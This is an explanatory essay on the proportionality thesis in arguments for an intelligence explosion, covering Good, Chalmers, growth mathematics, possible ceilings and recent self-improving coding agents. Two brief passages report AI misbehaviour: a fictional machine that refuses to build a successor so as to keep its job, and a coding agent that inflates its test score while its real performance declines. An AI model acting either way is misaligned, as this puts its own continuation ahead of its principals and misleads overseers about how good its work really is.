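# The Proportionality Thesis: Do Gains in Intelligence Bring Equal Gains in the Ability to Design Intelligence?

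## What does the proportionality thesis say?

The proportionality thesis is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in *The Singularity* (2010), while examining an older argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one, and intelligence rapidly rises far above the human level. If the thesis is false, each generation may add less intelligence than the one before, and the process may stall not far above its starting point.

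Recursive self-improvement is the wider process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 with formally defining this much older idea as self-improvement that increases the capacity to improve, not just performance on some task. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term much more loosely. He applies it both to an AI system that edits its own files and to one that builds a new system from scratch, even when humans do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, and the proportionality thesis bears on whether it would become one.

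For decades the subject was speculative, but by late 2026 several companies were working on recursive self-improvement, including one called Recursive (*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count recursive improvement among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

### Good's argument and the gap in it

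The older argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked towards it for more than a decade. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) guessed that once a machine could do its own programming, it would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) added that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point.

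*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the most quoted version of the thesis. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He also thought it would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

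Good's argument is very short, and Chalmers spells out the steps. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines. It can therefore design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that humans can design. Humans designed this machine, so it is no more intelligent than the best machine they can design. The machine can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each later one. Good left this repetition unstated, though Ord is surely right that it is implicit in what he wrote.

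Every step here is a comparison, such as "more intelligent" or "better at designing", with no amount specified. Suppose that humans stand at 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a machine at 110. Successors at 120, 130 and 140 would fit the argument, but so would successors at 111, 111.1 and 111.11, a series in which every machine is more intelligent than its designer and none ever reaches 112. Good gives no reason to expect the first series over the second. He comes closest to giving a quantity when he guesses that, if someone could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. This is an estimate of what the first ultraintelligent machine would cost, and doesn't tell us how much better a machine it could design.

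A parody of the argument makes the gap easier to see. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recalls a teacher in a Berkeley audience who remarked that the reasoning might also apply to teaching. A superteacher would be someone trained to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Few people will believe this. Chalmers offers two reasons for doubt. It is far from clear that we can train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, because the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. A defender of the original argument can answer that designing AI is different from teaching. That may be true, but the case for an explosion then depends on that difference, which Good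 does not discuss in his few sentences.

### Two wordings and two readings

Chalmers uses AI+ for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ for intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning is meant to show that AI+ leads to AI++. Chalmers says this requires that increases in intelligence (or increases of a certain sort) always lead to "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He later writes "proportionate (or greater)", so larger gains also satisfy the thesis.

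Chalmers worded the thesis slightly differently in 2012. In this version, if the intelligence of systems of a certain class increases by δ, the intelligence of the systems they can design also increases by δ. The symbol δ (delta) comes from the 2010 paper, where it stands for the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator.

There are two ways to measure a gap, and the thesis changes depending on which we use. Suppose again that humans are at 100, and that they build the best machine they can design, which is at 110.

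On the additive reading, δ is a difference, here 10 points. The machine is 10 points above its human designers, so its best design must be at least 10 points above theirs, which puts the next machine at 120 or more. The two machines after that score at least 130 and 140.

On the ratio reading, δ is a factor, here 1.1. The machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its designers, so its best design must be at least 1.1 times as intelligent as theirs. The next machine has an intelligence of at least 121, and the one after that at least 133.1.

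| Generation | Additive reading (at least) | Ratio reading (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (humans) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 |
| 3 | 130 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 200 | 259.4 |
| 50 | 600 | about 11,700 |

Starting from 100, gains of 10% per generation and gains of ten points per generation stay close for the first few generations, but by the fiftieth the results differ by a factor of nearly twenty. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the same distinction for growth rates. A change from 1 to 2 units equals a change from 2 to 4 in relative terms, but a change from 2 to 3 in absolute terms. Equal steps are therefore shrinking percentages, since ten points is a 10% gain for a designer at 100 but only about a 5% gain for a designer at 190. As long as systems can design something more intelligent than themselves, the ratio reading is harder to satisfy.

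Which did Chalmers mean? He used both. In 2010 Chalmers first introduces δ as a difference. He then notices that an opponent might deny that any number of such steps adds up to AI++, and he blocks this by making δ a ratio and AI++ a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. In 2012 Chalmers goes back to a fixed difference when he answers the AI researcher Drew McDermott, yet he discusses the superteacher in percentages. The ratio reading seems the better candidate for the official one. It fits the word "proportionate", and it is the one that Chalmers builds into his formal version. There G is a system's intelligence and G′ is the intelligence of the best system that it could create, which we can call its design ability. If one system's G exceeds another's by some factor, its G′ must exceed the other's by at least the same factor. (Both readings presuppose a scale on which points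 or percentages of intelligence mean something, and Chalmers concedes that the argument will fail on some rescaled measures.)

The word "always" is also stronger than the argument requires. Chalmers grants that one might reasonably doubt whether the thesis holds for all possible systems and all the way to infinity. His argument would still work if the thesis held for only one class of systems, one value of δ, and a limited number of generations, such as 100, provided that this many were enough to reach superintelligence. A single exception would therefore not seriously threaten the argument, but a general weakening of returns within this range would.

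### Intelligence, design ability and time

The proportionality thesis relates how intelligent a system is (G) to how intelligent a system it can design (G′). It does not cover how soon the system does so, although discussions of the intelligence explosion often fail to distinguish the three.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh has objected that believers in a singularity confuse intelligence at a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at that task. Yampolskiy (2017) quotes and answers this objection in *The Singularity May Be Near*. The objection has some force against Good's few sentences, but less against Chalmers, because he states the link between the two as a separate assumption and names the ways it could fail, one of which is that more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

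The thesis also does not guarantee that any system can design one more intelligent than itself. If the best design were always 90% as intelligent as its designer, doubling the designer's intelligence would double the design's, and the thesis would be true on the ratio reading. But a designer with an intelligence of 100 would produce a machine at 90, which would produce a machine at 81. To argue for an intelligence explosion, Chalmers also needs the premise that humans can create something more intelligent than themselves, and his formal proof combines that premise with the thesis.

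Ord calls the time it takes to get from one system to its improved successor the generation time, and he treats it as separate from how much each generation adds. If intelligence rises by 10% per generation, it takes eight generations to double. That is eight months if each generation takes a month, or 240 years if each takes thirty years. The thesis is equally true in both cases, though only the first looks like an explosion. Thorstad therefore grants that the thesis would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the improvements come quickly enough.

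Chalmers claims that AI++ would arrive "soon after" AI+, which he accepts could mean within decades. He supports this timing with a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own. He also stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence, which distinguishes the thesis from the speed explosion, in which faster AI researchers produce faster computers ever sooner. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, tried to separate speed explosions from intelligence explosions more carefully, and Chalmers agreed with him that the boundary is hard to draw. Chalmers thought that a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years would be many levels beyond us, whether or not we called it merely fast.

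Design ability is a capacity that a system may never use. Chalmers therefore adds the words "absent defeaters" to his premises. A defeater is anything that prevents systems from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of resources or a decision not to build a successor. Good had earlier noted an example from science fiction, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job.

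### The place of the thesis in the argument

Chalmers called the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and said that denying it was perhaps the most promising way for an opponent to resist. But he found the thesis somewhat plausible, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, in that humans or their machines might choose not to continue.

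Hutter described Chalmers's paper as the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal, and the symposium on it included 26 commentaries by philosophers, AI researchers and others. Chalmers counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical, only three of which addressed his arguments in detail. None of the 26 focused on the proportionality thesis. He called this "a mild disappointment", because he was inclined to think that the success of his arguments and the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on that thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences.

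## How does the thesis lead to an intelligence explosion?

The thesis leads to an intelligence explosion because gains in intelligence compound, like interest on savings. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, its best design will be at least 10% better than theirs, and the same holds for every later machine. In 2010, Chalmers turned this idea into a short proof that needs one premise besides the thesis and doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing.

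### The definitions

Chalmers defines a parameter as a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. A parameter G measures a capacity if systems with more of that capacity always get higher numbers. For now, G can be a measure of intelligence.

As before, a system's design ability, G′, is the G of the best system it could create. The creation has to be fairly direct. Chalmers does not count our less intelligent ancestors as having created us, even though we evolved from them.

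G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever system a has a higher G than system b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

This is the proportionality thesis on the ratio reading. We can rearrange the inequality to get

G′(a) / G(a) ≥ G′(b) / G(b),

which means that the ratio of design ability to intelligence never falls as intelligence rises.

Finally, G is self-amplifying relative to a system if that system's G′ is greater than its G and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream of it. A system is downstream if a chain of creations leads to it from the starting system, with G rising at every step.

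### The induction

Let AI₀ be us, and assume that G is self-amplifying relative to us. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Our G′ is greater than our G, so we can create a system AI₁ that is more intelligent than we are. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as we are. By strict tracking, its design ability is at least δ times ours: G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
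3. We were able to create AI₁, so our design ability is at least G(AI₁). The design ability of AI₁ is therefore at least δ × G(AI₁), and it can create a system AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to each later system, so G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).

Chalmers leaves the first half of step 3 to the reader. Since δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually exceeds any finite number, so G rises without limit if there are no defeaters.

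Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases can approach a limit. That is true, but Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each step must be at least as large as δ. The proof is valid, so anyone who expects the gains to shrink has to reject the thesis.

If intelligence rises 10% per generation, it is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level after n generations. A hundredfold rise therefore takes 49 generations, since ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3. The table gives the number of generations for other rates.

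| Gain per generation | Generations for a 100-fold rise | Generations for a 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 695 |
| 5% | 95 | 142 |
| 10% | 49 | 73 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 |
| 100% | 7 | 10 |

The number of generations needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the height of the target. With a gain of 10% per generation, a target ten times as high adds 24 generations, whereas cutting the gain to 1% adds more than 400.

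The proof is rather cautious because it takes δ from the first machine that humans actually build. Suppose we could build a machine at 110 but build one at 101 instead. The proof then guarantees gains of only 1% per generation. But our ratio of design ability to intelligence is 1.1, and under the thesis this ratio never falls, so the machine at 101 could build one at 111.1 or more. If every later system built the best successor it could, the gains would be at least 10% per generation from then on.

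### The starting point

The earlier series of 100, 90 and 81 satisfied the thesis, although every machine in it was less intelligent than its designer. The proof therefore also needs the starting condition that our own G′ is greater than our G. This condition puts the ratio G′/G above 1, and the thesis keeps it from falling.

Without the starting condition, the ratio could stay at 0.9 forever, as in that series. It could also be exactly 1, in which case every system could build its equal but nothing better.

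The ratio could also be below 1 for humans but above 1 at some higher level. Suppose that designers with an intelligence of 100 can build nothing better than 90, while designers at 150 can build a machine at 165. This is consistent with the thesis, because 1.5 times the intelligence brings more than 1.8 times the design ability. Humans could not start an explosion by designing machines, but our descendants could if natural selection raised them to 150.

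Chalmers uses "failure of takeoff" for the obstacle in which more intelligent systems are possible but we aren't at a point from which we can create them. He thinks we probably are at such a point for some capacities, including programming. The takeoff point could even lie below the human level, in which case a fairly unintelligent system that could improve itself would eventually overtake us. His theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and he regarded humans as the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence.

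It matters which capacity the starting condition refers to, as an experiment with AI agents shows. These are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent could improve another program in 50 rounds of changes. That program graded solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and it initially scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. In the median run, the initial agent did not raise this score. But when the researchers let the same initial agent rewrite itself while it worked on other tasks, some of the rewritten versions could produce much better graders.

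So the initial agent had almost no ability to build a better grader, but it could begin a line of better builders. If G is the ability to build agents, the starting condition requires the second ability. This result is still far from an explosion. Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying language model fixed, and they did not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Generations and calendar time

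The induction proceeds by generation and doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Thorstad reads the model as one of exponential growth, which is right if all generations take equally long. If they don't, the same 10% gains can produce very different patterns of growth over time.

Suppose the first generation takes a month. If every later one also takes a month, intelligence rises a hundredfold in just over four years. If each generation takes 10% less time than the one before, the hundredfold rise takes less than ten months. But if each takes 10% longer, perhaps because better systems are harder to build and test, the rise takes about 88 years. In this last case intelligence grows at a steady rate of about 10 points per month on a scale that puts humans at 100.

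### Programming ability as G

The proof does not depend on general intelligence, which some critics doubt exists or can be compared across humans and machines. G can be any self-amplifying capacity that we can compare between systems. Chalmers suggests programming ability. It is reasonable to think that we can create better programmers than ourselves, and that they could do the same. Thorstad rejects the argument's conclusion but accepts that the argument could use another term in place of "intelligence".

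Researchers have since built systems that depend on something like this suggestion. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code. Zhang and colleagues assume that self-improvement is fundamentally a coding task, so an agent that becomes better at coding also becomes better at improving itself. They point out that few other skills have this property. An agent that becomes better at writing poetry need not become better at modifying its code, so poetry would be a poor choice for G.

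Even in coding, an agent's skill is fairly loosely connected to how well its descendants perform. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) examined two self-improving systems that use agents' scores on coding tests to choose which ones to develop further. The correlations between these scores and the best results of the agents' descendants were between about 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Some agents that scored well therefore had descendants that did poorly.

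If the test scores are a fair measure of G and the descendants' results a fair measure of G′, strict tracking fails here, because it doesn't allow even one pair in which the better coder is the worse designer. I would not put too much weight on this, though. -

The induction needs strict tracking only along a single line of descent, so a search that finds one good line can succeed despite many bad ones. Wang and colleagues built a system that judges agents by their descendants' results. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of a set of 60 software tasks, the system found one that solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The best result in a family of agents is only a rough measure of G′, because it also depends on how many descendants the system happens to produce.

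Researchers can test design ability more directly by giving an earlier and a later improvement procedure the same starting system and budget, then comparing what they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test. Without one, a better final system may only show that an unchanged procedure ran for longer. Of the 26 studies in their sample that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 made such a comparison. A successful swap test would show that design ability had risen, but to test the thesis, researchers would also have to measure whether it had risen in proportion to intelligence.

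### Capacities that rise with G

An explosion in programming ability would matter to most people mainly because other capacities would increase with it. Chalmers calls any other capacity we care about H, and connects it to G by a much weaker relation than strict tracking. G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which all systems exceed that level of H. In that case, if G rises without limit, H does too.

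Loose tracking allows H to rise very slowly. Suppose that H starts at 10 points and gains one point each time G doubles. G loosely tracks H, but a hundredfold rise in H would take 990 doublings of G, or about 7,200 generations if G grows by 10% per generation. Skill at noughts and crosses fails the condition, because no system can do better than perfect play.

The capacities Chalmers has in mind include doing science, making weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these are not self-amplifying, so they will explode only if they are suitably related to a self-amplifying capacity, G. He finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness. But for a given capacity H, it is enough for G to loosely track H′, the capacity to create systems with H. A brilliant designer may be able to create happy systems even if it is not happy itself.

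### Weaker assumptions that would still be enough

The thesis needs to hold only for one class of systems and a limited number of generations, but the successors must stay in that class. Suppose it holds only for systems that learn from data. Humans must then be able to build a system of this kind that surpasses them, and each such system must be able to build a better one that also learns from data. If the best designs at some stage were of a different kind, the proof would not cover what those designs could build.

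The table above gives the number of generations for which the thesis has to hold to produce a hundredfold rise. A gain of about 4.7% per generation would be enough over 100 generations. Chalmers adds that two capacities could amplify each other even if neither could amplify itself alone. For example, building a better AI researcher might take both programming skill and scientific judgement, and the new system might then be better at both.

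An explosion could happen even if the thesis were false. Suppose that humans have an intelligence of 100 and can build a machine at 150, but that every later generation gains only 10%. The machine is 50% more intelligent than its designers, yet its best design, at 165, is only 10% better than theirs, which contradicts the thesis. Intelligence would still rise a hundredfold in 46 generations. An explosion requires the ratio of design ability to intelligence to stay far enough above 1 for long enough, and a ratio that keeps falling towards 1 may not do so.

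## Can each generation be smarter than the last and still never pass a ceiling?

Each generation can be smarter than the last and still never pass a ceiling if the gains shrink quickly enough. Among the ways the thesis might fail, Chalmers lists the possibility that a 10% increase in intelligence could yield only a 5% increase at the next generation, then 2.5% at the one after, and so on. If humans are at 100, the first five machines score 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but however long the series continues, none passes a ceiling of about 121.4.

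Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes the same point with a system whose gains halve with each generation. He says it will never more than double its intelligence. Halving the gains always produces a ceiling, but its height depends on the size of the first gain. Walsh is right if the first gain is 50 points on our scale, since 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on adds up to 100. A first gain of 10 points would put the ceiling at 120, and a first gain of 500 points would put it at 1,100.

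Intelligence above a ceiling of this kind may still be possible. Chalmers lists "limits in intelligence space" and "diminishing returns" as separate but overlapping obstacles. In his example, a machine at 200 might be possible, but no machine in the series is good enough at design to build one.

### How close to proportional is close enough?

In Chalmers's example, each gain in intelligence brings a gain in design ability only half as large, which is a long way from proportional. A simple formula shows what happens when the shortfall is smaller. It is only an illustration, and Chalmers does not use it:

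G′ = cG^e

Here G and G′ are intelligence and design ability, as before, and c is a constant. The exponent e is the design elasticity, the percentage rise in design ability that follows a 1% rise in intelligence. The thesis requires e to be at least 1.

With e = 0.5, the formula makes design ability equal to c times the square root of intelligence. If humans at 100 can build a machine at 110, then c is 11. The machine at 110 can build one at 115.4, which can build one at 118.2. These gains of 10%, 4.9% and 2.4% are very close to Chalmers's. The ceiling is 121, where design ability no longer exceeds intelligence. A machine at that level could build only its equal, because 11 times the square root of 121 is 121.

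For other values of e, suppose the first machine is δ times as intelligent as its human designers and every system builds the best successor it can. The second machine is then δ^e times as intelligent as the first, the third is δ^(e²) times as intelligent as the second, and so on. When we multiply these ratios, the exponents add up to 1 + e + e² + …, which equals 1/(1 − e) if e is below 1. The ceiling is therefore δ^(1/(1 − e)) times the starting level. The table shows the results for a first gain of 10%.

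| Design elasticity (e) | Ceiling, as a multiple of the human level | Generations for a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | never |
| 0.97 | 24 | never |
| 0.98 | 117 | 168 |
| 0.99 | about 13,800 | 66 |
| 1 | none | 49 |
| 1.02 | none | 35 |

Chalmers offers a hundredfold rise in intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. Reaching it requires an e of about 0.979, or about 0.983 if it has to happen within 100 generations. So the thesis is enough for superintelligence, but slightly less than proportional gains may be enough too.

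With a moderate shortfall, such as an e of 0.9, a machine that is 10% more intelligent is still about 9% better at design, which many people would loosely call proportional. Yet intelligence levels off at 2.6 times the human level.

How close e must be to 1 for intelligence to rise a hundredfold depends on the size of the first gain. If the first machine is only 1% more intelligent than its designers, the required e is about 0.998. It falls to 0.91 if the machine is 50% more intelligent, and to 0.85 if it is twice as intelligent. If humans could somehow build a machine ten times as intelligent as themselves, an e of just over 0.5 would be enough.

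These ceilings are also very sensitive to small changes in e. Raising e from 0.97 to 0.99 raises the ceiling from 24 times the human level to nearly 14,000 times, so if we knew only that e was 0.98, give or take 0.01, we would know very little about where growth ends. Ord similarly warns that the behaviour of AI feedback models in general depends on very fine differences near the borderline, while our measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

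Help from outside the loop can also raise the ceiling. When returns are nearly proportional, even modest help that comes only once can raise it a great deal. Suppose faster chips make every designer's best work 10% better, which raises c by 10%. The ceiling then rises by 21% if e is 0.5, but by about 160% if e is 0.9.

### Shrinking gains without a ceiling

In this formula, any fixed elasticity e below 1 produces a ceiling. But e could rise as systems become more intelligent, and then there may be no ceiling even if e never reaches 1.

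The additive reading of the thesis provides an example. If every system can build one exactly 10 points better than itself, the percentage gains shrink towards zero. The elasticity is 0.91 for a designer at 100 and 0.99 for a designer at 1,000. Because it is below 1 at every level, the thesis is false on the ratio reading. But intelligence still passes every finite level, reaching a hundred times the human level after 990 generations. If the elasticity had stayed at 0.91, intelligence would have remained below three times its starting level.

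*The Singularity May Be Near* answers Walsh with a more extreme case, the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms shrink towards zero but whose sum grows without limit. If the gain in intelligence at generation n is 10%/n, the first two gains are 10% and 5%, as in Chalmers's example, but the third is 3.3% instead of 2.5%, and there is no ceiling.

Diminishing returns need not lead to a limit, but growth without a limit can still be too slow for an explosion. If generation n is 10%/n smarter than the one before, intelligence takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to rise tenfold. At one generation per second, the tenfold rise would take about 190 years, and a hundredfold rise would take nearly two trillion years.

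A series of percentage gains has a ceiling if and only if the gains, written as fractions, add up to a finite total. If that total is s, the ceiling is between 1 + s and exp(s) times the starting level, where exp(s) is 2.718… raised to the power s. In Chalmers's example the gains add up to 0.2, so the ceiling is between 1.2 and 1.222 times the human level. The sum grows without limit if the gain never falls below a fixed minimum, such as 1%, but it also does so if the gains follow the harmonic series, whose terms shrink toward zero.

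Ord calls the corresponding requirement in his own model the boundlessness condition. He measures gains as amounts added, not as percentages, and finds that adding 1/n at generation n is enough for unbounded growth, while amounts that shrink only slightly faster may not be. (The standard growth equations behave differently from the formula above. Ord notes that in them diminishing returns alone can slow growth but never stop it, which he puts down to their simple power-law form.)

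The line between growth that has a ceiling and growth that doesn't is too fine for anyone to observe. Gains of 10%/n have no ceiling, while gains of 10%/n^1.01 have one at about 23,000 times the starting level. If both series start at 100, after 620 generations the first has reached 200 and the second 196. Ord concludes more generally that returns over a finite period can't settle how a process will end, unless we make strong assumptions about the form of the relationship. He still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against.

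In practice, though, it hardly matters which of these two series has a ceiling, because both grow extremely slowly. The total rise in intelligence before the gains shrink is what matters. Suppose 48 generations each gain 10%, and the gains then start to halve, as in Chalmers's example. This series also has a ceiling, but at 107 times the human level.

### McDermott's objection

McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, called the argument for an intelligence explosion unsound because ever-smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series.

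Under Chalmers's definitions, a machine counts as the next in the series only if it is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ, the gap between the first machine above human level (AI₁) and its human designers. In the series that starts 110, 115.5, 118.4, the machine at 110 is AI₁ and δ is 10 points. Its successor at 115.5 is only 5.5 points better, so it does not count as AI₂, and the series stops after one machine.

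So if gains shrink as they do in McDermott's case, the argument fails because a premise is false, not because its logic is faulty. The false premise is that each AIₙ will be followed by an AIₙ₊₁, and it depends on the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers seems right on the narrow point, but his reply doesn't show that the argument is sound. Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. McDermott called the argument "unsound", and it is if gains shrink exponentially, however carefully Chalmers defined his terms. Defining which machines count as members of the series doesn't make it possible to build them. The reply keeps the argument valid, but only by making it depend entirely on the thesis. McDermott's formal point, however, gives no reason to think that the gains would shrink.

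McDermott also objected that no method for improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he relies on an extendible method only for the step from human-level AI to something slightly better, where a small extension is enough. He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, rather than one method leading all the way to superintelligence, so the limits of one method need not limit the series of systems. McDermott accepts that machines could be more intelligent than any human, so the two mainly disagree about how far above human intelligence the ceiling is.

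### What could cause a ceiling?

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, which could lie at very different heights.

| Source of the ceiling | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to gain knowledge, can lose an unbalanced game and may be unable to predict a chaotic system. |
| Available resources | Even the best hardware and software would have the energy of only one star to begin with, and expansion beyond it would be slow. |
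| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing. |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power. |
| Training data | The data lack a lot of information in many fields, especially what people can't easily put into words. |
| Starting system | The first AI may have limitations that stall its successors early. |

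Ord observes that people often tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the first of these limits, and so picture the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If one of the other limits takes effect sooner, the result could be much less impressive. Two explosions might also end at different levels.

The first kind of ceiling is the easiest to prove and perhaps the least informative. Hutter points out that no chess player can do better than to search every line of play to the end of the game, although that search is far too large to carry out. He then describes a general measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1 and averages an agent's performance over all possible environments. Intelligence has an upper limit on this measure because a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run AIXI.

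It is harder to say how far below the limit we are. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to it but says he can't rule it out. If they are far below it, outsiders might see something indistinguishable from an explosion. Walsh finds no reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit, and little reason to think the limit must be far above us. So the existence of a limit is only weak evidence against an explosion.

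*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. It describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, a system that only revises itself internally stays within its current "computational layer". It also describes a mathematical argument that language models cannot improve without limit by training on their own output, unless they keep receiving outside information or gain an ability to construct symbolic models.

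Neither result establishes how high the bound is. Chalmers made this point in 2012 against Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers could never create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that even if human minds belong to the same class as ordinary computers, so do the minds of mice and apes. The class would then include everything from a mouse to Einstein, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the top. A system can also avoid the second result's bound fairly easily by running experiments or testing its code, because both give it information from outside.

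Ceilings set by a type of hardware or algorithm can move. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research that becomes harder as it approaches the limit of the current paradigm. Improvements amplify one another as long as the boost they give to later research outweighs the growing difficulty. Near the limit, the difficulty always outweighs the boost, so the amplification is temporary. A new architecture or training method can raise the limit and restart the amplification, and Burtsev suggests that progress could come in several separate bursts.

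Burtsev's simulations show that AI can advance much faster when it contributes to AI research, even if the ceiling stays fixed. He places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way. Without feedback from AI to AI research, human-level AI takes 24 years and superintelligence another 72. With strong feedback, the second interval shrinks to less than six months. Even in a weaker case, where amplification ends before human-level AI, superintelligence arrives after about 25 years instead of 96. Burtsev chose these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. He also assumed that superintelligence lies below the ceiling, so we can't infer from the simulations whether a real paradigm would reach it.

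Some ceilings come from the test rather than the system. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) uses the example of an exam scored out of 100. If a system's score keeps rising, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero, because their total can't exceed the marks available. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the software-testing agent started at 40%, so its descendants could score at most two and a half times as high, however good they became. Shrinking gains on such a test are therefore poor evidence that design ability is running out.

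Open-ended scores, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, have no such cap. *Audit the Scaffold* still predicts that progress on them will level off, but doesn't prove it. A weak coding agent may run out of useful changes to make, and an agent that keeps optimising against the same fixed tests will eventually overfit to them. An agent may also learn to inflate the score, so that it keeps rising while real performance gets worse.

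## On what scale of intelligence does "proportionate" have a meaning?

"Proportionate" has a meaning only on a scale where ratios of intelligence are meaningful, and nobody has established such a scale. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitions well enough that its conclusion describes what we would ordinarily call AI far above the human level.

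Chalmers's definition of a measure requires only that more capable systems get higher numbers, so the numbers give the systems' order but not the size of the gaps between them. He adds in brackets that one might also require the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". The thesis needs this extra requirement because it compares ratios.

### One series of machines on three scales

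Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last on a scale G, where humans score 1. We could also measure the same machines by the base-2 logarithm of G, which counts doublings above the human level, or by G/(1 + G), which runs from 0 to 1. All three scales rank the machines in the same order.

| Generation | G | Logarithm of G | G/(1 + G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (humans) | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
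| 1 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 0.548 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.38 | 0.722 |
| 49 | 107 | 6.74 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 13.75 | 0.9999 |

On the original scale, the thesis holds exactly. On the logarithmic scale, every generation adds the same amount, so the second machine scores twice as high as the first, but the third scores only 1.5 times as high as the second. The percentage gains shrink, so the thesis is false on this scale. On the scale from 0 to 1, the scores level off as if the machines were approaching a ceiling.

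Changing the scale used to measure intelligence changes percentage gains, and therefore any claim about diminishing or increasing returns. It doesn't affect which machines get built, when they arrive, or whether one of them passes a named level, such as outperforming every human engineer. If a system can design only its equal, that is also true on every scale.

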